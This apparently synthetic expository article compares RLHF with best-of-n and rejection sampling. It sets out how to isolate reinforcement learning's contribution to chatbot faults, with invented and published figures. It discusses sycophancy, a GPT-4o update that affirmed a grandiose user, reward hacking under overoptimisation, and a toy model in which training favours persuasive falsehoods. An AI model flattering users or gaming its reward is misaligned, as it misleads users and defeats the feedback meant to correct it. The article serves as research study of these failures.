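# Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning in RLHF: how to compare it fairly with rejection sampling

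## Two ways to use a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. OpenAI used RLHF for its InstructGPT models in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made the method famous. People often blame it for chatbots' verbosity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy).

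A simpler way to use the reward model, without reinforcement learning, is to have the language model write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. If this method also produces flattering or long-winded answers, reinforcement learning did not cause them.

### From demonstrations to scores

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities together determine the probability of every complete response. A model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy. Each time a user sends a prompt, the software draws one response from that distribution.

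Pretraining on web text produces a policy that continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was only pretrained. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model, still with next-token prediction, on good answers that people have written to a collection of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT. The fine-tuned model is usually the reference policy, the starting point for both methods compared here.

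Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness often have no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the next stage collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

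A reward model learns from these comparisons to give any response a score. Engineers usually build it from a language model by swapping the last layer for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a person prefers the first response depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first response leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is informative only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

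Reward models predict human judgements fairly roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted a fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy. If labellers tend to favour long answers or answers that agree with the user, the scores can reflect that tendency too.

### Training against the scores

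In the reinforcement learning stage, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model supplied the feedback.

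Here, "RLHF" means only training a policy by reinforcement learning against a reward model learned from human preferences. People often use the term more loosely to cover everything that happens to a model after pretraining. As Lambert stresses, RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Written as a formula, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises reward minus a penalty for drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

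$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further in search of reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta^{-1}$ in place of $\beta$ in the penalty, so in its formulas a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

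The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each response the new policy writes, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy shows how much more probable it has become. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.

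Suppose that a user states something false and that only two responses are possible, agreeing and correcting. The reference policy agrees half the time. After training, the policy agrees 90% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats.}$$

A policy that always agreed would have a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Raising agreement from 50% to 99% produces a divergence of 0.64 nats, while raising it from 1% to 50% produces 1.61, although both are changes of 49 percentage points. The penalty is largest when a policy favors responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Researchers often call the divergence that a method may use its KL budget.

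### Selecting by the scores

Best-of-n uses the same reward model without any further training, so the language model's weights don't change. For each prompt, the reference policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. The extra computation happens at the time of use, since each answer shown to the user requires writing and scoring n responses.

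The combined procedure is still a policy in the sense above, because it defines a probability for every response. Those probabilities differ from the reference policy's, so best-of-n also has a nonzero KL divergence, which grows slowly with n. Raising n has roughly the same effect as lowering $\beta$ in RLHF, because both favour high-scoring responses more strongly.

The two-response example shows how best-of-n sampling and RLHF can produce the same fault. If the reward model scores agreement one point above correction, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that labellers prefer agreement 73% of the time. Best-of-3 returns a correction only when all three draws are corrections, which happens one time in eight, so agreement rises from 50% to 87.5%. In RLHF, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results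 so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, this puts the odds of agreement at $e^2$ to 1, or 88%. Both methods therefore turn a 73% preference among labellers into agreement about 88% of the time. The example assumes that training reaches the exact solution and that every agreeing response earns the same score, neither of which is guaranteed in real training runs.

"Rejection sampling" has two meanings in this literature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses it as another name for best-of-n, and so do Shapira and colleagues. Lambert uses it for a training method that generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on those. The term comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a convenient distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test.

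The difference matters for any claim about causes. Best-of-n leaves the model frozen and chooses afresh for every prompt. Fine-tuning on selected responses changes the weights, and whatever the model picks up from the chosen answers can carry over to prompts for which nobody selected anything. "Best-of-n" below always means the version with frozen weights, and "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" means the version that trains. (A close relative, distilled best-of-n, trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have returned.)

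### When the score stops tracking quality

Both methods optimise the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, rather than what people actually want. The gold reward is the independent standard for judging the result, such as fresh human ratings, a check for factual accuracy or, in many experiments, a larger reward model that stands in for people. Overoptimisation is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Many papers call much the same thing "reward hacking".

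Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these proxies with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n. Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell. The setup is artificial, since a single model replaces many people who disagree with one another, but it shows that overoptimisation also happens without reinforcement learning.

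*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found a similar result with a more concrete gold standard, correct answers on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It applied best-of-n to three reference models without changing their weights. As n grew, the reward model's score rose, while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. The theoretical analysis in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) also finds that best-of-n is open to reward hacking, even when judged by how often its answers win pairwise comparisons. The paper proposes a variant that provably avoids the problem.

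The preference data should matter whichever optimiser one picks. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution and a set of comparisons is the policy's only information about them. They prove that the achievable gain in gold reward grows at most like the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget brings no further gain because the comparisons contain no more information. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this law fitted well for both best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the reference policy's responses by an exponential of their scores. However, policy tilting is the ideal that RLHF aims for, and a PPO training run may not reach it.

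### The question, and what a fair test requires

When a chatbot flatters or rambles, the usual evidence does not show whether using the same reward model only to select responses would have produced the same fault. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that, according to Lambert, it affirmed a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The episode shows that something went wrong in the model's development, but not which part of the process was at fault. Shapira and colleagues reviewed research on sycophancy after RLHF and found that it was mostly observational and often could not determine whether the cause was the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or an interaction between them.

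The answer determines what developers should fix. If best-of-n produces the fault just as strongly as PPO, switching to another optimiser will not remove it, and developers have to change the reward model or the comparisons used to train it. If best-of-n produces much less of it, they have reason to work on the training step, perhaps with a stronger penalty or a shorter run. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one, so the source must be the learned scores. They therefore derive a correction to the reward that penalises agreement. Their argument concerns the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, so it leaves open what an actual training run adds.

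A comparison between the two methods can settle that only if it holds four things equal. The amount of optimisation must match, since comparing a long training run with best-of-4 would mostly show which method optimised harder. The reward model must be the same, because otherwise a difference in flattery may come from a difference in what the two reward models score highly. The prompts must be the same, because a policy may flatter on questions of opinion and hardly at all on arithmetic. The decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature and length limit, must also match, because they change a model's output even when its weights and the reward model stay fixed.

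## Which difference counts as the contribution of reinforcement learning

When a model flatters its users more after RLHF than before, the increase can come from the reward model's scores, from training on high-scoring answers by any method, or from the reinforcement learning algorithm itself. "The effect of reinforcement learning" could mean any of these or all of them together, so researchers have to define which effect they are estimating before they design an experiment.

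### The failure rate as a function

Let $F$ be the failure rate, meaning the share of a model's answers on a test set that show the fault. It depends on six things:

$$F = F(a, r, D, k, d, s)$$

The method $a$ is the way of using the scores, such as best-of-n or PPO. The other arguments are the reward model $r$, the prompts $D$ (those in training as well as those in the test), the amount of optimisation $k$, the decoding settings $d$ and the random seed $s$. The contribution of reinforcement learning is then a difference between two failure rates in which only the method changes:

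$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\big[F(\text{RL}, r, D, k, d, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[F(a', r, D, k, d, s)\big]$$

The formula averages over seeds because two PPO runs with identical settings produce different policies. It does not specify $a'$, the method that stands for "the same scores without reinforcement learning", and the result depends heavily on which method is chosen.

Writing the failure rate this way makes it easier to see which arguments a comparison changes. If a researcher samples from a PPO model at one temperature and runs best-of-n at another, both $a$ and $d$ change. If a journalist compares a company's new chatbot with last year's, all six arguments may change. The arguments can also interact. Reinforcement learning might add nothing to sycophancy after a short run but a lot after a long one, so $\Delta$ at one value of $k$ is a poor predictor of $\Delta$ at another.

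### Four contrasts

The simplest comparison is between the reference policy and the model after reinforcement learning. Both the method and the amount of optimisation change, from no RL to RL and from zero to whatever the training run used, so the difference measures the whole effect of optimising the reward. It shows whether the finished model is worse than the one it started from, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

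Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n removes the part of the effect that comes from using the scores at all. But RL still changes two things at once, the optimiser and the model's weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, nevertheless accepts comparisons between best-of-n and PPO in some contexts, because researchers can measure the KL divergence of both.

Changing the weights matters because what a policy learns on some prompts can carry over to others. If agreeing with users earned high scores in conversations about films, the trained policy might also agree with a user's mistake about a drug dose, even if the reward model would score a correction higher. Best-of-n would favour the correction. But any training on high-scoring answers could cause this spillover, so it should not be attributed to reinforcement learning itself.

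Distilled best-of-n makes it possible to measure the spillover separately, since a comparison between best-of-n and its distilled version shows the effect of moving the selection into the weights. (This holds only if the distillation works, which it often doesn't.)

The remaining comparison is between the distilled model and the RL model. Both have updated weights, learned from the same reward model, and answer with a single sample. Any remaining difference comes from how the RL stage learns, which is the closest match to what people mean when they say that reinforcement learning made a chatbot sycophantic. A model fine-tuned with rejection sampling can replace the distilled model here, since it is also trained on selected answers.

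The following sycophancy rates are invented, and they assume that the arms match in every respect except the method.

| Arm | Sycophancy rate (invented) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | |
| Best-of-n | 32% | +12 points |
| Distilled best-of-n | 34% | +2 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | +4 points |

Of the 18 points by which the RL model outscores the reference policy, 12 come from best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on the selected answers adds 2, and the RL algorithm adds the remaining 4. A study that compared only the reference policy and the RL model would credit all 18 points to reinforcement learning. A study that compared best-of-n with RL would report 6, which is much closer to 4 but still includes the 2 points that any training on the selected answers would have produced.

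The useful number depends on the decision. A developer who could serve best-of-n instead of the PPO model would avoid 6 points of sycophancy. One who needs a model that answers in a single draw could avoid 4 points by distilling instead of running PPO. A better reward model could remove more than the 12 points, because the later steps also learn from its scores. If it never favoured agreement, the whole 18 points might disappear.

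The split also depends on how well the distilled model copies the selection, and a poor copy makes reinforcement learning look more to blame than it is. Suppose the distilled model had copied the selection badly and reached just 27%. The distillation step would then show a fall of 5 points, and the RL step would show a rise of 11 points instead of 4, although the RL model had not changed.

### How to train the selection into the weights

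A method that imitates best-of-n needs to know what distribution it is imitating. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it as

$$\pi_{(n)}(y \mid x) = n\,Q_x\big(r(x,y)\big)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $Q_x(r(x,y))$ is the share of the reference policy's responses to prompt $x$ that score no higher than $y$. The formula treats each individual response as very improbable, which is reasonable for text of any length. With $n = 8$, a response of median score becomes one sixteenth as likely as it was, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and the very best responses become 8 times as likely.

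Only the rank of a response matters in this formula. Doubling every score would not change the answers best-of-n returns, but it would shift the exact solution of the RLHF objective further towards high-scoring responses unless $\beta$ doubled too. The formula also gives a simple test of a distilled model. The reward model scores a best-of-n answer above an ordinary answer from the reference policy with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 88.9% for $n = 8$. A distilled model whose answers win far less often has not learned to imitate best-of-n.

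The obvious way to distil best-of-n sampling is to fine-tune the model on best-of-n answers to many prompts. With unlimited data, this would in theory recover the best-of-n distribution, but Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference model. They attributed this to the method's inefficient use of data. For each prompt, it trains on the best of eight responses and discards the other seven.

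Their remedy is to keep the worst response as well. For a given $n$ they calculate how much best-of-n widens the gap in log-probability between the best and the worst of the samples. On average the gap grows by

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

which is about 18 nats for $n = 8$. A second loss term trains the model towards exactly this gap. Used alone, the term has a loophole, since a model can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, provided the worst one falls faster. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long responses. The BoNBoN method therefore combines the two losses. Fine-tuning on the best response keeps its probability up, and the contrast with the worst response makes better use of the data.

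Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using a dialogue task and a Reddit summarisation task. In a set of dialogue examples chosen for similar win rates, the BoNBoN model with $n = 8$ beat the reference about 85% of the time, close to the 88.9% for exact best-of-8. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a related method, IPO, which both train on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. At comparable win rates, DPO and IPO could nearly double the average response length.

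The experiment has no RL arm, so it can't show what PPO would have added. It also used the same off-the-shelf reward model to supply the preferences and score the results, so it had no independent gold reward that could reveal overoptimisation.

#### BOND

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, shows that the best-of-n distribution is itself the exact solution of a KL-penalised RLHF problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the response's rank and the penalty coefficient is $1/(n-1)$. (The paper adds a small correction for responses that the policy is likely to draw more than once.) Best-of-8 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of one seventh. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, this reward penalises bad responses more than it favours excellent ones over good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder to hack than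 an ordinary reward.

BOND trains the policy to match the best-of-n distribution by reducing two KL divergences at once. The forward divergence, from best-of-n to the policy, grows when the policy gives too little probability to responses that best-of-n would return, and reducing it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples. The backward divergence, from the policy to best-of-n, grows when the policy generates responses that best-of-n would rarely return. Its gradient is a policy gradient, the same kind of update that reinforcement learning uses. In a summarisation experiment with $n = 8$, an equal mixture of the two reduced both divergences, while the supervised part alone produced lower-ranked responses.

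The method can also run in rounds. Applying best-of-2 to a policy that already imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4 of the original, and ten rounds give best-of-1,024. Each round needs only two samples per prompt from the previous policy. A practical version called J-BOND works this way, using a slowly updated copy of the policy as the previous policy. Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, run at four penalty strengths. J-BOND reached a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four, but the comparison didn't measure faults such as flattery.

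BOND is an awkward choice for the distilled arm, since half of its loss is a policy gradient and Sessa and colleagues call it an RLHF algorithm. If BOND and PPO turned out equally sycophantic, the cause could still be something they share as reinforcement learning methods. A distilled arm meant to exclude reinforcement learning should use supervised or contrastive losses on a fixed set of samples, as BoNBoN does.

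#### Variational best-of-n

The overlap is useful for another purpose. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only the backward divergence and minimise it with PPO. Apart from the constant weighting, a simplified form of their objective is the usual RLHF objective with the reward replaced by the logarithm of the rank:

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log Q(r(y))\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

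Their comparison with standard PPO therefore keeps the algorithm and changes the objective. Comparing supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples with variational best-of-n changes the algorithm instead, since both methods aim at the best-of-n distribution but only variational best-of-n uses reinforcement learning. Together, the two comparisons split the last step of the invented example, the 4-point gap between the distilled model and the RL model, into a part due to the algorithm and a part due to the objective.

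Amini and colleagues tested all of these methods, along with DPO and BoNBoN, on a small task in which GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They varied the strength of optimisation in each method and identified the models on the Pareto front, those for which no other fine-tuned model offered a higher score at a lower KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced half of the points on the front, whether the score was win rate or average reward. Standard PPO produced 33% of them for average reward but only 4% for win rate. Plain best-of-n did better than every trained model. Amini and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples could not achieve a good trade-off between score and KL divergence.

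The objective evidently matters even when the algorithm stays the same, although standard PPO ran with a software library's default settings and might have done better with tuning. A second experiment, on summarisation with Pythia-2.8b, used a separate, larger reward model as judge. Variational best-of-n clearly beat standard PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1.

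Neither task measured a chatbot fault, but plain supervised fine-tuning failed in both this paper and the BoNBoN paper, which matters for experiments on sycophancy. It is the distilled arm that takes the least compute and the one most likely to fall short of best-of-n. Any shortfall is counted in the share credited to reinforcement learning.

### AlpacaFarm

An older study, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), shows how large that shortfall can be. It built a test bed for methods that learn from human preferences and ran best-of-n, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO in one setting. LLaMA 7B was first fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better answer in each pair. All three methods used a reward model trained on these choices, and a further 20,000 unlabelled instructions were available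 for training.

Dubois and colleagues ran the study twice, once with crowdworkers as annotators and once with simulated annotators. The simulation used 13 prompted versions of OpenAI models and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, to imitate disagreement among people. Without this variability, they found, the overoptimisation seen with human data did not appear. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

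The paper calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning "expert iteration". For the main results, Dubois and colleagues ran one round of it, fine-tuning the starting model on best-of-n answers to new instructions. They judged every method by how often annotators preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 test instructions.

| Method | Win rate, simulated feedback | Win rate, human feedback |
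|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

With human feedback, best-of-n gained 6.4 points over the starting model, and expert iteration kept only 1.4 of them. Dubois and colleagues concluded that getting the benefit of best-of-n through training is not straightforward, and that this might be why more complex algorithms such as PPO are useful. A weak distilled arm can also exaggerate the contribution of RL. PPO leads expert iteration by 9.4 points but best-of-n by only 4.4, so someone who took expert iteration as a faithful copy of best-of-n would credit the RL algorithm with more than twice its actual lead over best-of-n.

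Even the smaller lead is uncertain. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 or 1.8 points. If the two rates are treated as independent, the 4.4-point lead with human feedback is less than two standard errors of the difference, and the 1.8-point lead with simulated feedback is less than one. The paper is also inconsistent about how many samples the method chose from in the human experiment. Its main results label the method best-of-1,024, but a later comparison gives 51% for best-of-16.

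Win rates measure quality rather than faults, but Dubois and colleagues also reported answer length. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. The paper labels the PPO figure as tokens, but answers were capped at 300 tokens, so the unit is almost certainly characters. If so, best-of-16 produced 81% of PPO's increase in length (292 of 359 characters) without changing the weights. A likely explanation is that the annotators favored longer answers. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time.

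We would expect this pattern if most of the verbosity came from the preference data, but the comparison doesn't meet the conditions set out above. Dubois and colleagues did not match the KL divergence of the two methods, and they sampled at temperature 1.0 for best-of-n and 0.7 for everything else. They also don't report an average length for expert iteration in the main text, so we can't tell how much of the last 67 characters comes from the change of weights and how much from the RL algorithm.

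### Newer comparisons

These four studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each include part of the design. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) compares supervised training with RL on the task of generating text without exposing private training data. Its baseline fine-tunes a generator on selected data, which in one version consists of best-of-n samples, and its main method applies RL anchored to the same kind of data. The RL version followed fine-grained instructions more closely, and *ACTG-ARL* attributes the extra gain to RL. The outcome measured is again success at the task, and the task is not very similar to conversation.

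For image generators, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) compares best-of-n with RL fine-tuning on a test of whether pictures match their descriptions. A single picture from the RL model scored at least as high as the best-of-n result. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the selected pictures, so we can't tell whether that simpler training would have done as well.

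*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) shows why the definition must also fix how many draws each arm gets. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. On a set of competition problems, the chance that a single draw was correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. But the chance that at least one of 128 draws was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, because RL had made the model's responses less varied.

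In the four contrasts, the distilled model and the RL model should each answer with one draw, and only the best-of-n arm should choose among several. Some recent methods train a model to perform well when best-of-n is applied to it afterward. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from distillation, in which the trained model must approximate the target on its own. A model trained for later selection may give poor single answers by design, so using it as the distilled arm would be misleading.

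### Is repeated rejection sampling already reinforcement learning?

The definition is hard to apply when a developer repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning over several rounds, each time with fresh samples from the updated model. If this counts as reinforcement learning, it belongs on the RL side of the comparison; otherwise, it can serve as the arm without RL.

There is a good case for counting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a legitimate "RL" method, with the quotation marks, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. That paper deals with questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Let $t$ be the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly. REINFORCE, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, follows the gradient of $t$. Fine-tuning on the correct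 samples alone follows the average gradient of their log-probabilities, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla t}{t} = \nabla \log t$$

On any single question the two methods push the policy in the same direction, and they differ in how much weight they give to each question. Rejection sampling pushes 100 times as hard as REINFORCE on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, and twice as hard on one that it gets right half the time. GRPO has an objective close to $\arcsin\sqrt{t}$, which gives weights of about 5 and 1 for the same two questions. On this account, rejection sampling and the RL algorithms are members of one family with different objectives. (With a finite number of samples the match to $\log t$ is approximate, and a reward model's continuous scores would need a separate analysis.)

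The case against counting rejection sampling as reinforcement learning is that each round is ordinary supervised learning. The model isn't trained on the rejected answers, so nothing directly lowers their probability, and the size of the reward has no effect after selection. *RewardBench 2* describes rejection sampling as a way to build a dataset for further training and reserves the term "reinforcement learning" for methods such as PPO and GRPO. AlpacaFarm's single round of expert iteration fits this description well, because all its training samples came from the frozen starting model, as they do in best-of-n.

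Both answers are defensible because the label "RL" covers several differences at once. PPO learns from samples of the current policy, it makes low-scoring responses less likely as well as high-scoring ones more likely, and its objective depends on the size of the scores. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the first feature but not the second, and a single round has neither. The repeated version can therefore serve as the control when testing whether the policy-gradient update causes sycophancy. It can't when testing whether the feedback loop does, because it also lets a slightly flattering model generate more flattering samples to learn from.

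The practical solution is to use a single round from the frozen reference policy as the distilled arm and to report the repeated version as a separate arm. If the repeated arm scored 37% in the invented example, with the amount of optimisation still matched, then 3 of the 4 points between the distilled model and the RL model would already appear with fresh samples and repeated selection, leaving 1 for the other features of the RL algorithm.

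## Arguments that reinforcement learning should, or should not, fail differently

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning should produce worse faults than best-of-n when both use the same reward model. Some expect reinforcement learning to destroy useful regularities the model learned from human text. Others reply that both methods only change how often the model gives answers it could already give.

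### Does training break useful correlations?

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote online that RLHF seemed no worse than other ways of getting useful work out of a language model, such as generating 100 outputs and having a different model select the best. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, argued in reply that filtering is safer.

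The argument's first premise is that human feedback is systematically wrong. Raters approve of an impressive-looking fabrication much more readily than of "I don't know". The second is that internet text that looks well reasoned is more often coherent and consistent with other information than text that doesn't, and that a model trained to predict internet text preserves some of that correlation. Raters go by the look of good reasoning, so their approval of a pretrained model's output is still some evidence of quality.

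davidad continued that reinforcement learning then pushes the model to produce whatever raters reward, which breaks the correlation between an answer's look and its substance. Filtering finished answers preserves that correlation, since every candidate still comes from the model that learned it. An answer that passes the filter is therefore more likely to have the qualities that raters thought they were selecting for.

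Shlegeris accepted the claims about feedback and pretraining but doubted that RL and filtering differ in this way. He replied that training with a KL penalty produces the tilted policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of its reward. He saw no general reason for this to cause more trouble than best-of-n, since both methods only reweight responses that the reference policy can already produce.

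Suppose that ratings and truthfulness are jointly normal across the reference policy's answers, with a correlation of 0.5. Selecting answers rated 3 standard deviations above average then also raises average truthfulness by 1.5 standard deviations. Training could in principle raise every rating by 3 standard deviations and leave truthfulness unchanged, which is the outcome davidad feared. But that change has a KL divergence of 6 nats from the reference policy, while exponential tilting reaches the same average rating with 4.5 nats and raises truthfulness by 1.5 standard deviations. The KL penalty therefore favours the policy in which truthfulness rises with ratings.

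A method that weights responses only by their score cannot change the proportion of true answers among responses to a prompt that have the same score. If some of the answers that score 2.0 are true and others are false, the method multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so the proportion that are true stays the same. Best-of-n and the tilted policy both work this way. If a trained policy's answers are true less often than the reference policy's answers with the same score, training has done something other than reweight by score.

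Shlegeris was not fully satisfied with his own reply, because it relies on the KL penalty, which he found somewhat unprincipled. The mathematics behind it is sound, though. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$. With the penalty coefficient written out, the objective equals

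$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with zero divergence from $\pi_\beta$. The formula also gives the divergence of an imperfectly trained policy from $\pi_\beta$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the policy falls 0.1 short of the best possible value, its divergence is 0.2 nats. The formula doesn't show how the two policies differ, and the difference could include a loss of truthfulness.

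Developers also don't always train the way the theorem assumes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL divergence. There is no particular reason to expect a run stopped early to end at the tilted policy for any value of $\beta$.

### Marks's three submodules

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, contributed a toy example to the discussion in which RL does worse than filtering. His model has three submodules. Submodule A's output is aimed at both truth and persuasiveness, B's only at truth, and C's only at persuasiveness. Three weights that add up to one set how much each submodule contributes to an answer. The answer's truth score is the weighted sum of what A and B produce, and its persuasiveness score is the weighted sum of what A and C produce. Raters can measure only persuasiveness.

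Since A contributes to both scores, the original model's more persuasive answers tend to be truer, so filtering for persuasiveness also raises truth. Marks assumed that RL hardly changes the submodules and instead adjusts their weights. RL then gives all the weight to A if A is more persuasive on average than C. Otherwise C gets all the weight, and the truth score drops to zero.

Suppose the weights start out equal and the outputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, around averages of 1 for A and B and 1.1 for C. C's advantage of 0.1 is enough for RL to move all the weight to C, so the average answer scores 1.1 for persuasiveness and 0 for truth. Answers from the original model that score 1.1 for persuasiveness have an average truth score of 0.87.

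Marks doubted that his example captures much of what goes wrong in real RLHF. His model is too rigid to reach the optimum under a KL penalty, because no setting of its three weights produces the tilted policy. Real neural networks are much more flexible. He also pointed out that overoptimisation occurs under best-of-n in practice, although his example predicts that it would not.

Another participant thought that the rigidity explained the whole result. Marks was less sure, because he didn't expect a real model to approximate the tilted policy especially well after RL fine-tuning either. The disagreement depends mainly on how closely networks trained with PPO approximate that policy. If they get close, Shlegeris's reply largely succeeds, and if they don't, something like davidad's mechanism could operate. Neither side offered measurements of how close they get.

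### What each method amplifies

Even if reinforcement learning reaches the tilted policy exactly, it does not give the same answers as best-of-n, because the two methods weight responses differently. For each method, Shapira and colleagues derived an identity that shows when that method makes a fault more common.

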